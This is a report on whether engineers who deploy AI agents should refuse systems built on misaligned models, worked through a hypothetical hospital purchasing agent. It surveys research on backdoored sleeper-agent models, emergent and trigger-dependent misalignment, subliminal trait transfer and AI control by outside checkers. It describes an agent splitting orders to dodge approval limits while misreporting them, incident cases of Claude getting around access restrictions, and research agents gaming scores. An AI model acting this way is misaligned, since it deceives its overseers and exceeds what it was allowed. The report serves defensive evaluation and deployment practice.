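# Refusing to Deploy AI Systems Built on Misaligned Models: What Engineers Can Do and What Professional Standards Would Require

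## How AI applications are built in layers, and what refusing means

An AI application is software that relies on a trained model for part of its work, such as answering customers, writing code or placing orders. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so many organisations rent or download one instead. Their engineers then adapt the model, connect it to other software and put it into service. If the model tends to act against the intentions of its developers and users, the application inherits that tendency. An engineer might refuse to deploy the application, and what her refusal amounts to depends on which parts of it she controls and what is wrong with the model.

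### The layers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of a general-purpose AI system into stages, which different developers sometimes carry out. Customers take no part in pretraining, where work on the model begins, or in post-training, which refines it. In pretraining, a developer feeds a neural network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and the network gradually learns patterns that let it interpret new material. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples, rewards some outputs and penalises others, and alternates this training with tests until the model meets its specifications.

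The developer can then add safeguards, such as filters that block harmful requests and answers. If it hosts the model on its own servers, it can do much more. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to powerful models, lists monitoring, limiting the rate of requests, updating safeguards, revoking access and discontinuing the model. The underlying model is the trained model together with its safeguards, and the provider is the organisation that trains it and supplies it to others.

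Fine-tuning adapts the model to a particular trade, and at this stage the provider and the customer begin to share control. How they share it depends largely on whether the provider hands over the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Providers of closed models keep the weights. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes one such arrangement, in which the customer cleans and uploads its data, the provider tunes and hosts the model on its own machines, and the customer pays one fee for the tuning and another for use.

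The customer controls almost all of the instructions and tools. Its engineers write the standing instructions that accompany each request and connect the model to databases, web browsers or ordering systems. Cursor, a coding product used as an example in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), combines models from several developers with its own instructions and tools. Enough of this surrounding software turns a model into an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human oversight. The last layer is deployment, where the customer decides who uses the system, for what, and with which permissions. A provider that hosts the model can still alter or withdraw it.

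*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) calls one organisation upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work; the recipient is downstream. For an engineer, upstream is whatever others did to the model before she received it, and downstream is everything people build on it afterwards. The paper uses more than 13,000 public documents to link about 9,700 organisations, and the result looks more like a network than a chain. One company can be upstream of a second and downstream of a third, and data from users flows back to the firms that train the next model. The paper maps organisations, not people, so one has to infer an engineer's position from what her employer buys and on what terms.

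### Three kinds of applied engineer

An applied engineer adapts, integrates or deploys an underlying model without having trained it. That description fits people with very different powers.

Some engineers use a provider's model through an interface, where their program sends a request to the provider's servers and receives an answer. These engineers control the model's instructions, tools and permissions, and they can recommend a different provider. They cannot inspect or rebuild the model, and the provider can change it while their application relies on it.

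Other engineers download open weights. Licences often let outside firms run such models commercially, host them where they like and fine-tune them, according to *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025). An engineer who holds the weights can also remove or replace the safety mechanisms, and the provider cannot recall her copy. But she may be unable to redo the pretraining. Rebuilding a model with a different mix of data or a different training objective takes materials that the original developer may never have released, according to *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which argues for fully open models. Some developers attach acceptable-use policies to their open models, as *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) records, but these restrict how people use a model and don't change how it tends to behave. The engineer and her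 employer are also responsible for all monitoring of the model in service, a duty that a hosting provider would otherwise share.

This report also covers product engineers inside AI laboratories who ship models that other teams trained. Their employer controls every layer, so it could respond to a refusal by retraining the model or withholding it from everyone. A customer firm whose engineer refuses can add its own controls, complain to the provider or buy elsewhere. Much of the recorded protest in the industry comes from laboratories and large technology companies, so applying its lessons to customer firms requires some allowance for this difference.

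### A purchasing agent in a hospital group

In a hypothetical case with a typical structure, a hospital group wants to deploy a purchasing agent. The agent will monitor stock levels, compare suppliers' offers and order supplies such as gloves, dressings and spare parts, handling 40,000 tasks a month. It runs on another company's model, which the group accesses through an API. Managers ask one of the group's engineers to approve the deployment.

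An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *when is misalignment just a bug*, imagines medical AI built in similar layers: a laboratory's base model, a company's medical system built on top, and a hospital's customised version, each with its own cycle of specification and checking. The hospital engineer can check her own layer. She can also rewrite the agent's instructions, take away a tool, or require a human signature above a certain sum. But she did not make the model and can see only part of what it does. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that an organisation using AI may be unaware of risks its suppliers built in.

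The *International AI Safety Report* lists three features of a deployment that affect how dangerous a loss of control would be: how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. A purchasing agent is far from the worst case on any of them, but patients depend on hospital supplies, the agent deals with outside firms, and it spends money. The number of tasks also matters, because a behaviour that appears once in 10,000 tasks would appear about four times a month in this deployment.

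### What "misaligned" means

A model is misaligned if it tends to pursue aims, or act in ways, that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, compares definitions based on a system's goals with definitions based on behaviour that results from defective objectives, and finds that both describe goals or behaviour that people did not intend or do not want. Behaviour is the more useful criterion for an applied engineer, who can observe what an agent does but can rarely establish what its goals are.

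Training can introduce the fault in two well-studied ways. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. The model may also learn the wrong goal from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot instead.

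Not everything that goes wrong in an AI application is misalignment. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, written at Google DeepMind, separate it from misuse and from mistakes by asking which party, if any, has bad intent. The purchasing agent can illustrate both distinctions and one more:

- The agent reads "10 boxes" as "10 gloves", and a ward runs short. This is an ordinary error.
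- The agent splits a large order into several small ones, each just below the sum that requires a human signature, and reports them as routine purchases. If it tends to do this, the model is misaligned.
- An employee tells the agent to favour a supplier who is bribing him, and the agent obeys. It is open to misuse.
- Managers tell the agent to buy from the cheapest source whatever the conditions in its factories, and it does so faithfully. The model has behaved well, and any objection is to the use.

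Error and misalignment are the hardest pair to tell apart in practice, because nobody intends either. Shah and colleagues reserve misalignment for harm that the AI causes "knowingly", but they interpret this broadly, to include biases that training has instilled and harmful acts that training has taught the model to treat as good. An engineer may do better to ask whether greater competence would fix the problem. Shah and colleagues list improved capabilities among the remedies for mistakes, and a more capable agent would presumably misread fewer labels, but it might well keep splitting orders. The *International AI Safety Report* cites early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to discover and exploit unwanted behaviour that feedback rewards by accident.

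Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that aligned AI would still carry a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise that risk. They have future, generally intelligent agents in mind, but the same reasoning applies to simpler agents, because a model that reliably does what its user wants will still do so when that user has been bribed.

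Companies do not always distinguish a misaligned model from an objectionable use of a model. IBM, for example, counts the use of an agent beyond its intended purpose as a misaligned action, in an account of AI agents that *Unmitigated?* (2026) quotes in a survey of how the largest companies respond to AI risks. By that account, the hospital could make a model misaligned by giving it the wrong job, and a decision by hospital managers would be mistaken for a defect in the provider's product. The distinction matters because managers can end an objectionable use themselves, but only the provider can retrain a closed model from the ground up.

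Misalignment is also a matter of degree. Thorstad remarks that a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned on the usual definitions. He is criticizing an argument about human extinction and disempowerment, but the point also applies to the hospital engineer. Most models are probably misaligned in some small respect, so she has no reason to refuse on that ground until she says how far the model is misaligned, how often and with what consequences.

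### Where responsibility goes

The division into layers affects what engineers see as their responsibility. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022; journal version 2023), Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents. They studied modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts that people can use without knowing how they work inside. The engineers mostly acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they thought preventing it was someone else's job, usually someone at another point in the supply chain.

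High in the chain, a researcher who had devised a general method for optimising models could think of no particular misuse that concerned him. Another engineer compared himself to a maker of pipe-making machines whose customer had turned the pipe into gun barrels, and he did not see how he could have stopped it. In the middle, an engineer who assembled translation demonstrations from open-source components did not take full responsibility for the framework underneath, and he assigned final responsibility to the client who deployed the service. Closer to the users, a technical lead who built virtual-reality software for defence clients also distanced himself from responsibility and was glad that programme managers stood between him and the customers. He felt that his own firm had built on sand, because its product depended on a Facebook platform he did not trust.

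Participants believed that developers have more control over a system's effects the closer their work is to a specific use. This is only partly true for misalignment. The hospital engineer has more say than the provider over what the purchasing agent may buy, but almost none over the tendencies of the underlying model. *Thinking Upstream* (Widder and Wong, 2023) restates the result in terms of "ethical debt", unaddressed flaws that someone further downstream has to deal with, and notes that downstream developers felt unequipped to do so.

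*Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) had earlier described developers who were committed to preventing harm but still placed the main responsibility on their users. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the outcome across whole supply chains as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly blame another. Widder and Nafus's interviews are few, predate current agents and concern harm in general, with no questions about misaligned models. But many of the interviewees build on other people's components, so the interviews are closer to the applied engineer's situation than most research on protest in technology firms. An engineer who refuses because of someone else's model has to reject the habit the interviews describe, because she is treating as her concern a fault that modular practice leaves to the model's builders.

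### Refusal and its neighbours

A refusal is an open decision to withhold one's work or approval from a deployment, with reasons given. Several other acts resemble it.

| Act | Does the engineer withhold her work? | Is it open? | Does she give reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Yes, from this deployment | Yes | Yes |
| Conditional approval | Until stated limits, tests or safeguards are in place | Yes | Yes |
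| Internal objection | No | Yes, within the organisation | Yes |
| Whistleblowing | Not necessarily | Sometimes; she may report in confidence | Yes, to someone outside her line of management |
| Resignation | Yes, from the employer altogether | Yes | Only if she chooses |
| Covert foot-dragging | In part | No | No |
| Sabotage | No; she damages the work | No | No |

Objection can gradually turn into refusal. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes an employee who says that she disagrees. Her employer tells her to get on with her job, and she either complies or keeps objecting until the employer threatens to dismiss her. She begins to refuse when she stops doing the work. The primer also mentions Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, an AI company that trains its own models, over concerns about the company's conduct and AI's threat to humanity.

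Conditional approval will often suit misalignment better than outright refusal, because misalignment comes in degrees. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) proposes introducing autonomous systems into society in stages, with each system as aligned as is reasonably possible at its stage and the remaining risk limited and justified. A hospital engineer could similarly approve the agent for low-value orders only, with a person signing the rest. Her approval is conditional only if she would withhold it when that condition isn't met.

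Foot-dragging can stop a project. One of Widder and Nafus's participants worked on a team whose client wanted garment workers tracked by computer. In video of the workers, she saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and the algorithm would have registered their breaks as idleness. Her team kept giving the project a low priority until the client went away. Nobody told the client or the employer why, so neither had any reason to act differently next time. Legal protection for whistleblowers depends on the country and the subject. Sabotage differs from both morally and practically, because a secretly broken purchasing agent deceives the hospital and could leave a ward without supplies.

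Engineers also refuse on different grounds. An engineer may refuse as a matter of conscience, meaning that she will not take part, or as a matter of professional judgement, meaning that nobody should deploy the system in its present state, and offer evidence that a colleague could examine. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (Wong, 2025) describes a case that shows why employers treat the two differently. Francine, who worked on user experience at a large software company, learned that a client was involved in harming migrant families. She and a co-worker drafted a letter saying that helping this client violated their personal values. A chief officer answered, in effect, that they should do their jobs, since otherwise anyone could stop work over personal values. The company then hired an outside contractor to help the client. This made some sense as a response to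 an objection of conscience, because Francine no longer had to do the work, and she was glad of that. But she was frustrated that it did nothing to stop the harm. Francine objected to a client, whereas an objection to a misaligned model will usually rest on professional judgement, and excusing the engineer who raises it does not address the problem she identified.

Groups and companies can refuse, as well as individuals. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) recounts that more than 4,000 Google employees signed a petition for withdrawal and several resigned after reports in March 2018 revealed that the company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under a contract known as Project Maven. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Employees petitioned collectively and resigned individually, but the company's refusal ended the work. Again, the staff objected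 to how the technology was used. They also had thousands of colleagues and an employer that owned the technology, neither of which a hospital engineer can count on. The closest she could come to Google's decision would be to persuade the hospital group to decline the product.

### Three tests of a meaningful refusal

A refusal is meaningful if it is informed, if the engineer can bear the consequences, and if it can change what her organisation deploys or on what terms. To be informed, she needs to know enough about the model and the deployment to give a reason that another engineer could check, but she doesn't need to be certain about the model. Some people can bear the consequences more easily than others. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* notes that the threat of dismissal may be enough to make someone with a mortgage and a family comply. To change the outcome, the refusal must be able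 to reach someone who makes the decision, though it is still meaningful if that person hears a good argument and overrules it.

Suppose the hospital engineer resigns a week before the launch and says only that she has found another job. She may know a lot about the agent's faults, and with a new salary she can evidently afford to leave. But she has given no reasons, so by definition she has not refused, and her resignation also fails the test of change. Managers have no reason to look at the model again, and her successor gets the same approval form without learning what she knew. If she is hard to replace, the launch may be delayed, but nobody will know from her resignation what to repair.

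Quiet reassignment is harder to judge. Suppose she tells her manager in writing that she will not approve the agent because it splits orders to avoid signatures, and the manager moves her to another project and passes the form to a colleague. She was informed, she refused, and she still has her job. Her refusal can still alter the terms of the deployment if her reasons go with the form and the colleague must answer them before signing. If the manager files them away, she is in Francine's position, with a colleague in place of the contractor. If the manager moved her at the first sign of doubt, before she had withheld approval, she never got the chance to refuse. Reassignment can look like a success because the employer has punished nobody, even when the agent goes live exactly as planned.

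## Whether a misaligned model can be made safe downstream

Refusing to deploy a system because its model is misaligned makes most sense if the engineer cannot fix the fault herself. If an afternoon of fine-tuning would reliably stop the purchasing agent from splitting orders, she should do that and approve the deployment. Research since 2024 suggests that the fix is rarely that easy. Developers can reduce many known faults with little training, but some tendencies survive later training, and others no longer show up in standard tests but persist in other situations. More thorough repairs also require a level of access to the model that the hospital engineer doesn't have, though she has much more control over what a faulty agent can do.

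### Tendencies that begin in pretraining

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether the text about AI in a model's early training affects how it behaves at the end of training. They trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 500 billion tokens (short pieces of text) from the web and another 50 billion of higher quality. Only the material about AI differed. One model was trained on ordinary text, and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which described AI systems behaving badly in one model's data and well in the other's.

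All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers gave each model 2,671 short scenarios with two possible actions, both before and after post-training. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can either follow its developers' specification or secretly make the successor loyal to its own values. The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned action.

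| What the model read about AI | Before post-training | After post-training | After, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Very little | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Extra examples of bad behaviour | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Extra examples of good behaviour | 9% | 13% | 9% |

Post-training narrowed the gap between the ordinary model and the one with good examples from 36 points to 22. The pattern was similar on 1,503 scenarios that no synthetic document had covered. Surprisingly, the model with bad examples ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. When they added the bad examples only towards the end of pretraining, the models stayed worse than the ordinary one after post-training, at about 45% compared with 35%.

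The last column matters most to an applied engineer, because she writes the standing instructions. Telling the ordinary model to be helpful, honest and harmless improved its score by about one point. The same instruction lowered the score of Llama 2 7B, an older open model tested for comparison, from 44% to 19%, which is still hardly reassuring. So instructions can help a great deal, but the engineer has to test them on her own model.

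The researchers also trained the finished models further on 1.86 million harmless conversations about Python code and multiple-choice questions. Misalignment rates generally stayed at their post-training levels. If that holds for other models, an engineer who fine-tunes an agent on hospital purchasing records should expect it to keep whatever tendency toward misalignment it already had.

The models were small and answered two-option questions, and the researchers trained each version only once. Their safety data mostly covered misuse and toxic content, with little on deception or power-seeking. They also used no reinforcement learning, which leading laboratories now rely on heavily. Better-targeted post-training might well remove more of the difference, but that is up to the provider.

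### Faults that fine-tuning adds or hides

Fine-tuning can also make a model misaligned. In 2025 Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples produces bad behaviour across many unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw, and the model then gave malicious replies to questions that had nothing to do with code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

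Wang and colleagues built similar sets of wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, trained models on them, and tested the models on 44 questions. Every set produced broad misalignment. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and a busy team would be more likely to miss them in its own training data. In training sets that mixed right and wrong answers, 25% wrong answers were enough to cause mild misalignment for health advice, and 75% for code.

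The size of the effect varies a lot. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training a small open model, OLMo 3 7B, on wrong advice raised its share of misaligned answers from under 5% to over 40%. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8% after training on medical data, 34.5% on financial data and 27.3% on sports data. But *Position* (2026), a critique of misalignment research, found rates of 5.9% and 4.5% after training on odd but harmless preferences in aesthetics and scatology, about as high as an earlier study had found with insecure code. A low rate is therefore weak evidence that the training data was malicious, but it is still a reason to retest a model after any fine-tuning, even on harmless data. Starting from a better model may not help much, since all four of Tice and colleagues' models became misaligned after training on bad medical,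 financial or sports advice.

Early results suggested that this kind of misalignment was easy to fix. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on about 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Using correct health advice instead, which is unrelated to code, reduced the rate to 0.5%. They warned that this did not show that light fine-tuning would fix other types of misalignment.

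An earlier experiment had already given reason to ask whether such training removes a fault or only hides it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, recounts the 2024 "Sleeper Agents" experiment, in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared in the input, and then to act harmfully. The behaviour survived fine-tuning on good examples, training on human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond safely to them. In some cases adversarial training made the models better at recognising their triggers, so they looked safer than they were.

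Hubinger and colleagues planted their triggers deliberately, which an ordinary developer might never do, but *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that triggers can also arise without anyone designing them. The researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. Misaligned answers to the standard questions almost disappeared. But when the researchers told the model to format its answers as Python strings, which resembled the insecure code, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that instruction.

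Mixing good and bad data in a single training set left more misalignment. With 20% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers 22% of the time with the formatting instruction and less than 0.4% of the time without it. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was harmless. The model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

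The purchasing agent fills in order forms and calls other software through fixed templates. If its training left a fault that appears with that kind of format, conversational tests could miss it. The engineer's own instructions might even trigger it. Dubiński and colleagues studied inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training to make bad behaviour seem expected, so the model is less likely to generalise from it. Some models trained this way on insecure code gave misaligned answers when their instructions merely described them as direct and honest. Training on a model's own outputs, or on written reasoning, reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

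Anyone who uses one model to write training data for another faces a further difficulty, because the student model can pick up a trait from the teacher through data that has nothing to do with the trait. Cloud and colleagues first showed this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), which follows their design, researchers told a teacher model that it loved cats, for example, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out any visible reference to the trait, fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the sequences, and asked the student 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal was.

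In a similar test in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), student models named the owl as their favourite in 9% of answers when their teacher model loved owls, and named crimson in 65% when it loved crimson. These rates were 0% and 3% when the teachers hated owls or crimson. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that reading the data for its meaning may not reveal what it teaches. If an engineer asks a faulty model to write clean examples for its own repair, those examples could pass the fault along.

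### Repairs that have worked

The evidence is more encouraging for faults that developers can detect and measure. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes a strategy in which the developer fine-tunes a pretrained model and audits it at several points, by examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If an audit turns up a warning sign, the developer looks for the cause, rewinds the fine-tuning as far as necessary, changes it and trains again. Monitoring after release gives the developer another chance to catch problems and return to training.

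The proposal works only if developers can detect misalignment and existing training methods are good enough to correct it once they know what is wrong. Anthropic gives a small example from its own work. Tests on partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 showed that the model was cheating on coding tasks, and changes to fine-tuning partially fixed the problem. The proposal also describes its weaknesses. A developer that keeps retraining a model until it passes the same audits risks selecting one that evades them. Some findings will be ambiguous, some repairs may mean discarding much of an expensive training run, and the method may stop working for systems that reason far better than people.

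Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) offer the strongest evidence for repair in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten faults in small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. The faults included deception, power-seeking, obedience to instructions hidden in the data a model processes, and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a stand-in for the goal. Order-splitting looks like reward hacking. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed training methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and compared scores.

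The best method for each of the ten faults also beat the untreated model on a test that the agents had not seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and, in almost all cases, to longer conversations designed to provoke the fault. For the seven faults on which experienced human researchers submitted ideas, the agents' methods beat the best human idea, although the humans had no chance to revise theirs. About three quarters of the methods used the target model's own outputs as training data. Such data can evidently be useful despite subliminal learning, at least when the faults are measurable and the agents can check the result.

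In a more realistic trial, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The early version had not yet had most of that training, so the trial tested a repair made inside the laboratory before release.

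The mitigation was also far from complete. In a side experiment by Chen and colleagues on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever a user believes, the complete set-up closed less than a third of the gap between the untreated model's score and a perfect one. They did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training. They also caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of those attempts became a reported result.

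*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) identifies a deeper problem. Much alignment research involves judgements that people find hard to check, so automated researchers could produce persuasive work with systematic errors that nobody notices. Chen and colleagues avoid much of this by choosing faults with established tests, and they acknowledge that their method cannot be used on a fault that has no test. That is a serious limitation for anyone worried about a fault that is rare or appears only in one hospital's order forms.

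### Which repairs an applied engineer can make

In most of these experiments, the researchers had the access of a provider or of someone who holds the weights, so the hospital engineer can't use many of the remedies.

| Repair | Engineer using a closed model | Engineer holding open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Change what the model read in pretraining | No | Rarely; it takes the original materials and a large budget |
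| Rewind fine-tuning and retrain, as Anthropic proposes | No | Only if the developer released earlier versions |
| Fine-tune on corrective examples | Only if the provider offers fine-tuning | Yes |
| Inspect or alter the model's internal workings | No | Yes, with specialist skills |
| Rewrite the standing instructions | Yes | Yes |

It is doubtful whether fine-tuning can make a misaligned model safe. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's API, so a customer with the same access could attempt the same repair, but the study's results are the best reason to distrust it. Wang and colleagues found internal features that distinguished their misaligned models from their aligned ones, but a customer who sees only a model's answers can't check for those features.

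An engineer with open weights is in a much better position. Chen and colleagues treated models that anyone can download, and published their code. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the hardware. She would still need tests for order-splitting, probably several, because Chen and colleagues found that training against a single test did not generalise. She would also need time, and an employer willing to include alignment research in a purchasing project. The models that Chen and colleagues treated for one fault at a time are far smaller than those that power leading agents, though larger teams of their agents reduced all ten faults together in a 72-billion-weight model.

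Product engineers inside laboratories can ask colleagues to roll back the model's training. For everyone else, complaining to the provider may be the most effective way to get the model fixed, and how long that takes depends on the provider.

### Limiting the harm instead

An engineer who cannot repair a model may still be able to contain it. Anthropic's essay contrasts its own approach with AI control, which aims to build safeguards outside the model that would let people use even a badly misaligned one without giving it a chance to cause severe harm. These safeguards are part of the application, so the hospital engineer can build them by narrowing the model's permissions, requiring human approval for some actions, and giving people a way to undo the rest.

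She can estimate what these measures achieve if she treats the inputs as assumptions. Suppose, as before, that misalignment spoils 1 task in 10,000. She would struggle to measure a rate that low, and no study gives a failure rate for purchasing agents. Suppose also that a checker (a person, a program or another model) examines every order before it goes out. The expected number of harmful orders that get through is the number of tasks, times the failure rate, times the share of failures the checker misses.

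| Assumed arrangement | Calculation | Harmful orders a month | Harmful orders a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 40,000 × 1/10,000 | 4 | 48 |
| Independent checker that catches 90% | 4 × 0.1 | 0.4 | About 5 |
| Checker that shares the model's fault and catches 50% | 4 × 0.5 | 2 | 24 |

The fivefold difference between the two checkers comes entirely from the assumed catch rates, but there are good reasons to expect a difference of this kind. A second copy of the same model may treat a split order as normal for the same reason that the first copy split it. A model from the same family is only somewhat better, because related models readily picked up each other's traits in the subliminal learning experiments. More checkers help only if they miss different orders. A second checker that also caught 90%, independently of the first, would cut the number missed from 0.4 to 0.04 a month, whereas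 one that missed exactly the same orders would leave it at 0.4.

Ordinary software may be the best checker for this fault. A short program can add up the agent's orders from each supplier in a day and hold them for a signature once the total passes a limit. A limit on each order wouldn't work, because the agent gets around it by splitting orders. The program must run in the hospital's ordering system, where the agent can't change it, and take its figures from the orders rather than the agent's summary.

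People are slower at checking, and even at one minute each, 40,000 tasks a month would take them about 667 hours. That is the work of four full-time employees and would remove much of the reason for having an agent. Human approval makes more sense for the few orders that are large, unusual or clinically important. Even then, the approver needs to see the supplier's terms and the actual stock level, because the agent's account of an order might be persuasive but wrong.

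The calculation also assumes a steady failure rate, which conditional misalignment gives reason to doubt. An average of 1 failure in 10,000 tasks could mean that one task in 1,000 contains a trigger and that the agent fails on a tenth of those. If the hospital then adopted a new order template that put the trigger in every task, the agent would fail on a tenth of its tasks, or 4,000 a month. The checker, which catches 90% of failures, would let 400 through. The engineer therefore needs a way to stop the agent quickly when the number of rejected orders jumps, and has reason to retest it whenever the model, the instructions or the templates change.

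### Which deployments can be made acceptable

Containment works best where each mistake is small, somebody will notice it in time, and the hospital can reverse it. The purchasing agent could meet those conditions for gloves, dressings and other routine goods. The hospital would give it a fixed list of suppliers, set daily limits enforced by outside software, delay orders before they become final, and keep enough stock to cover a failed delivery. The model would be as misaligned as before, and under the assumptions above a harmful order would still get through every two or three months, but it would usually lead to a return or a late box of gloves. Whether that is tolerable depends on the hospital's alternatives as well as on how often harmful orders get through and how much harm they do.

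The same agent would be much harder to justify if it managed scarce drugs or parts for life-support machines with no reserve stock. One missed order could injure a patient before anybody corrected it, and cutting failures from 48 a year to five would still leave five that could do so. The agent could still prepare these orders if a person checked each one against independent records. But if managers insisted that it place them alone, no downstream measure discussed here would make it safe to deploy a model known to be misaligned in this way.

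Containment also fails when the agent can change its own limits, when the only checker is likely to have the same fault, or when nobody can tell a good result from a bad one. An agent that recommends a ten-year supply contract may have narrow permissions and need a person to sign the contract, but that person may have no independent way to judge the advice. In these cases the engineer has to get the model repaired or replaced, limit it to work that someone can check, or withhold her approval.

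## What an engineer can find out about the underlying model

The hospital engineer has to know what is wrong with the model, whether she repairs the purchasing agent, contains it or refuses to approve it. She can read what the provider and outside evaluators publish, and she can run her own tests. She may learn a good deal this way about how the agent could fail, but she is much less likely to learn how often it will split an order.

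### Documents, evaluations and incident reports

Providers publish most of what they disclose about a new model in a system card, which describes the model's tests, known faults and safeguards. OpenAI released the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with the model on 3 September. The card is useful to anyone building a purchasing agent, because OpenAI tested Astra in simulated workplaces and counted unauthorised transactions. Engineers should check a card again after launch, because providers may revise it. Six days after releasing Astra's card, OpenAI added a fuller account of what its alignment tests could not establish. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on health questions because it had misconfigured the original tests, so customers could have relied on wrong scores for up to 19 days.

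Outside evaluators check some of a provider's claims, often with limited access. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. METR, another evaluator, reviewed part of Anthropic's assessment of its own models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that they worked only from Anthropic's report and that Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions. Their review can show whether Anthropic's argument is coherent, but it can't independently confirm the facts.

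Incident reports may be closer to the engineer's problem. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and getting around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. A purchasing agent also submits forms and runs into restrictions. Anthropic left out the organisations' names and some details, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so an outside engineer can't reconstruct what happened.

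Public databases are more useful to an engineer for finding incidents than for judging them. The OECD's entry *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), for example, has an AI-generated summary. A lack of reports is also weak evidence of safety. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, Anthropic told the US securities regulator in October that its monitoring does not cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour.

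The hospital can also ask for a contract that requires the provider to give notice before the model changes, share fuller test results, or warn of faults that other customers have found. A small customer may have to accept standard terms, though, and the engineer may not know the terms unless she asks the legal department.

### What European law requires

Article 53(1)(b) of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep up-to-date documentation and give it to companies that intend to build those models into their own AI systems. The documentation must give these companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act.

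Annex XII sets out the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, release date, architecture, number of parameters and licence. The provider must also explain how to integrate the model, what inputs and outputs it handles and, where applicable, what kind of data it was trained on and where that data came from.

This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers for breaches since 2 August 2026. For models that were on the market before the duty began, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers may protect their trade secrets. Open-source models with public weights are exempt unless the Act classes them as having systemic risk, a category that covers the most capable models.

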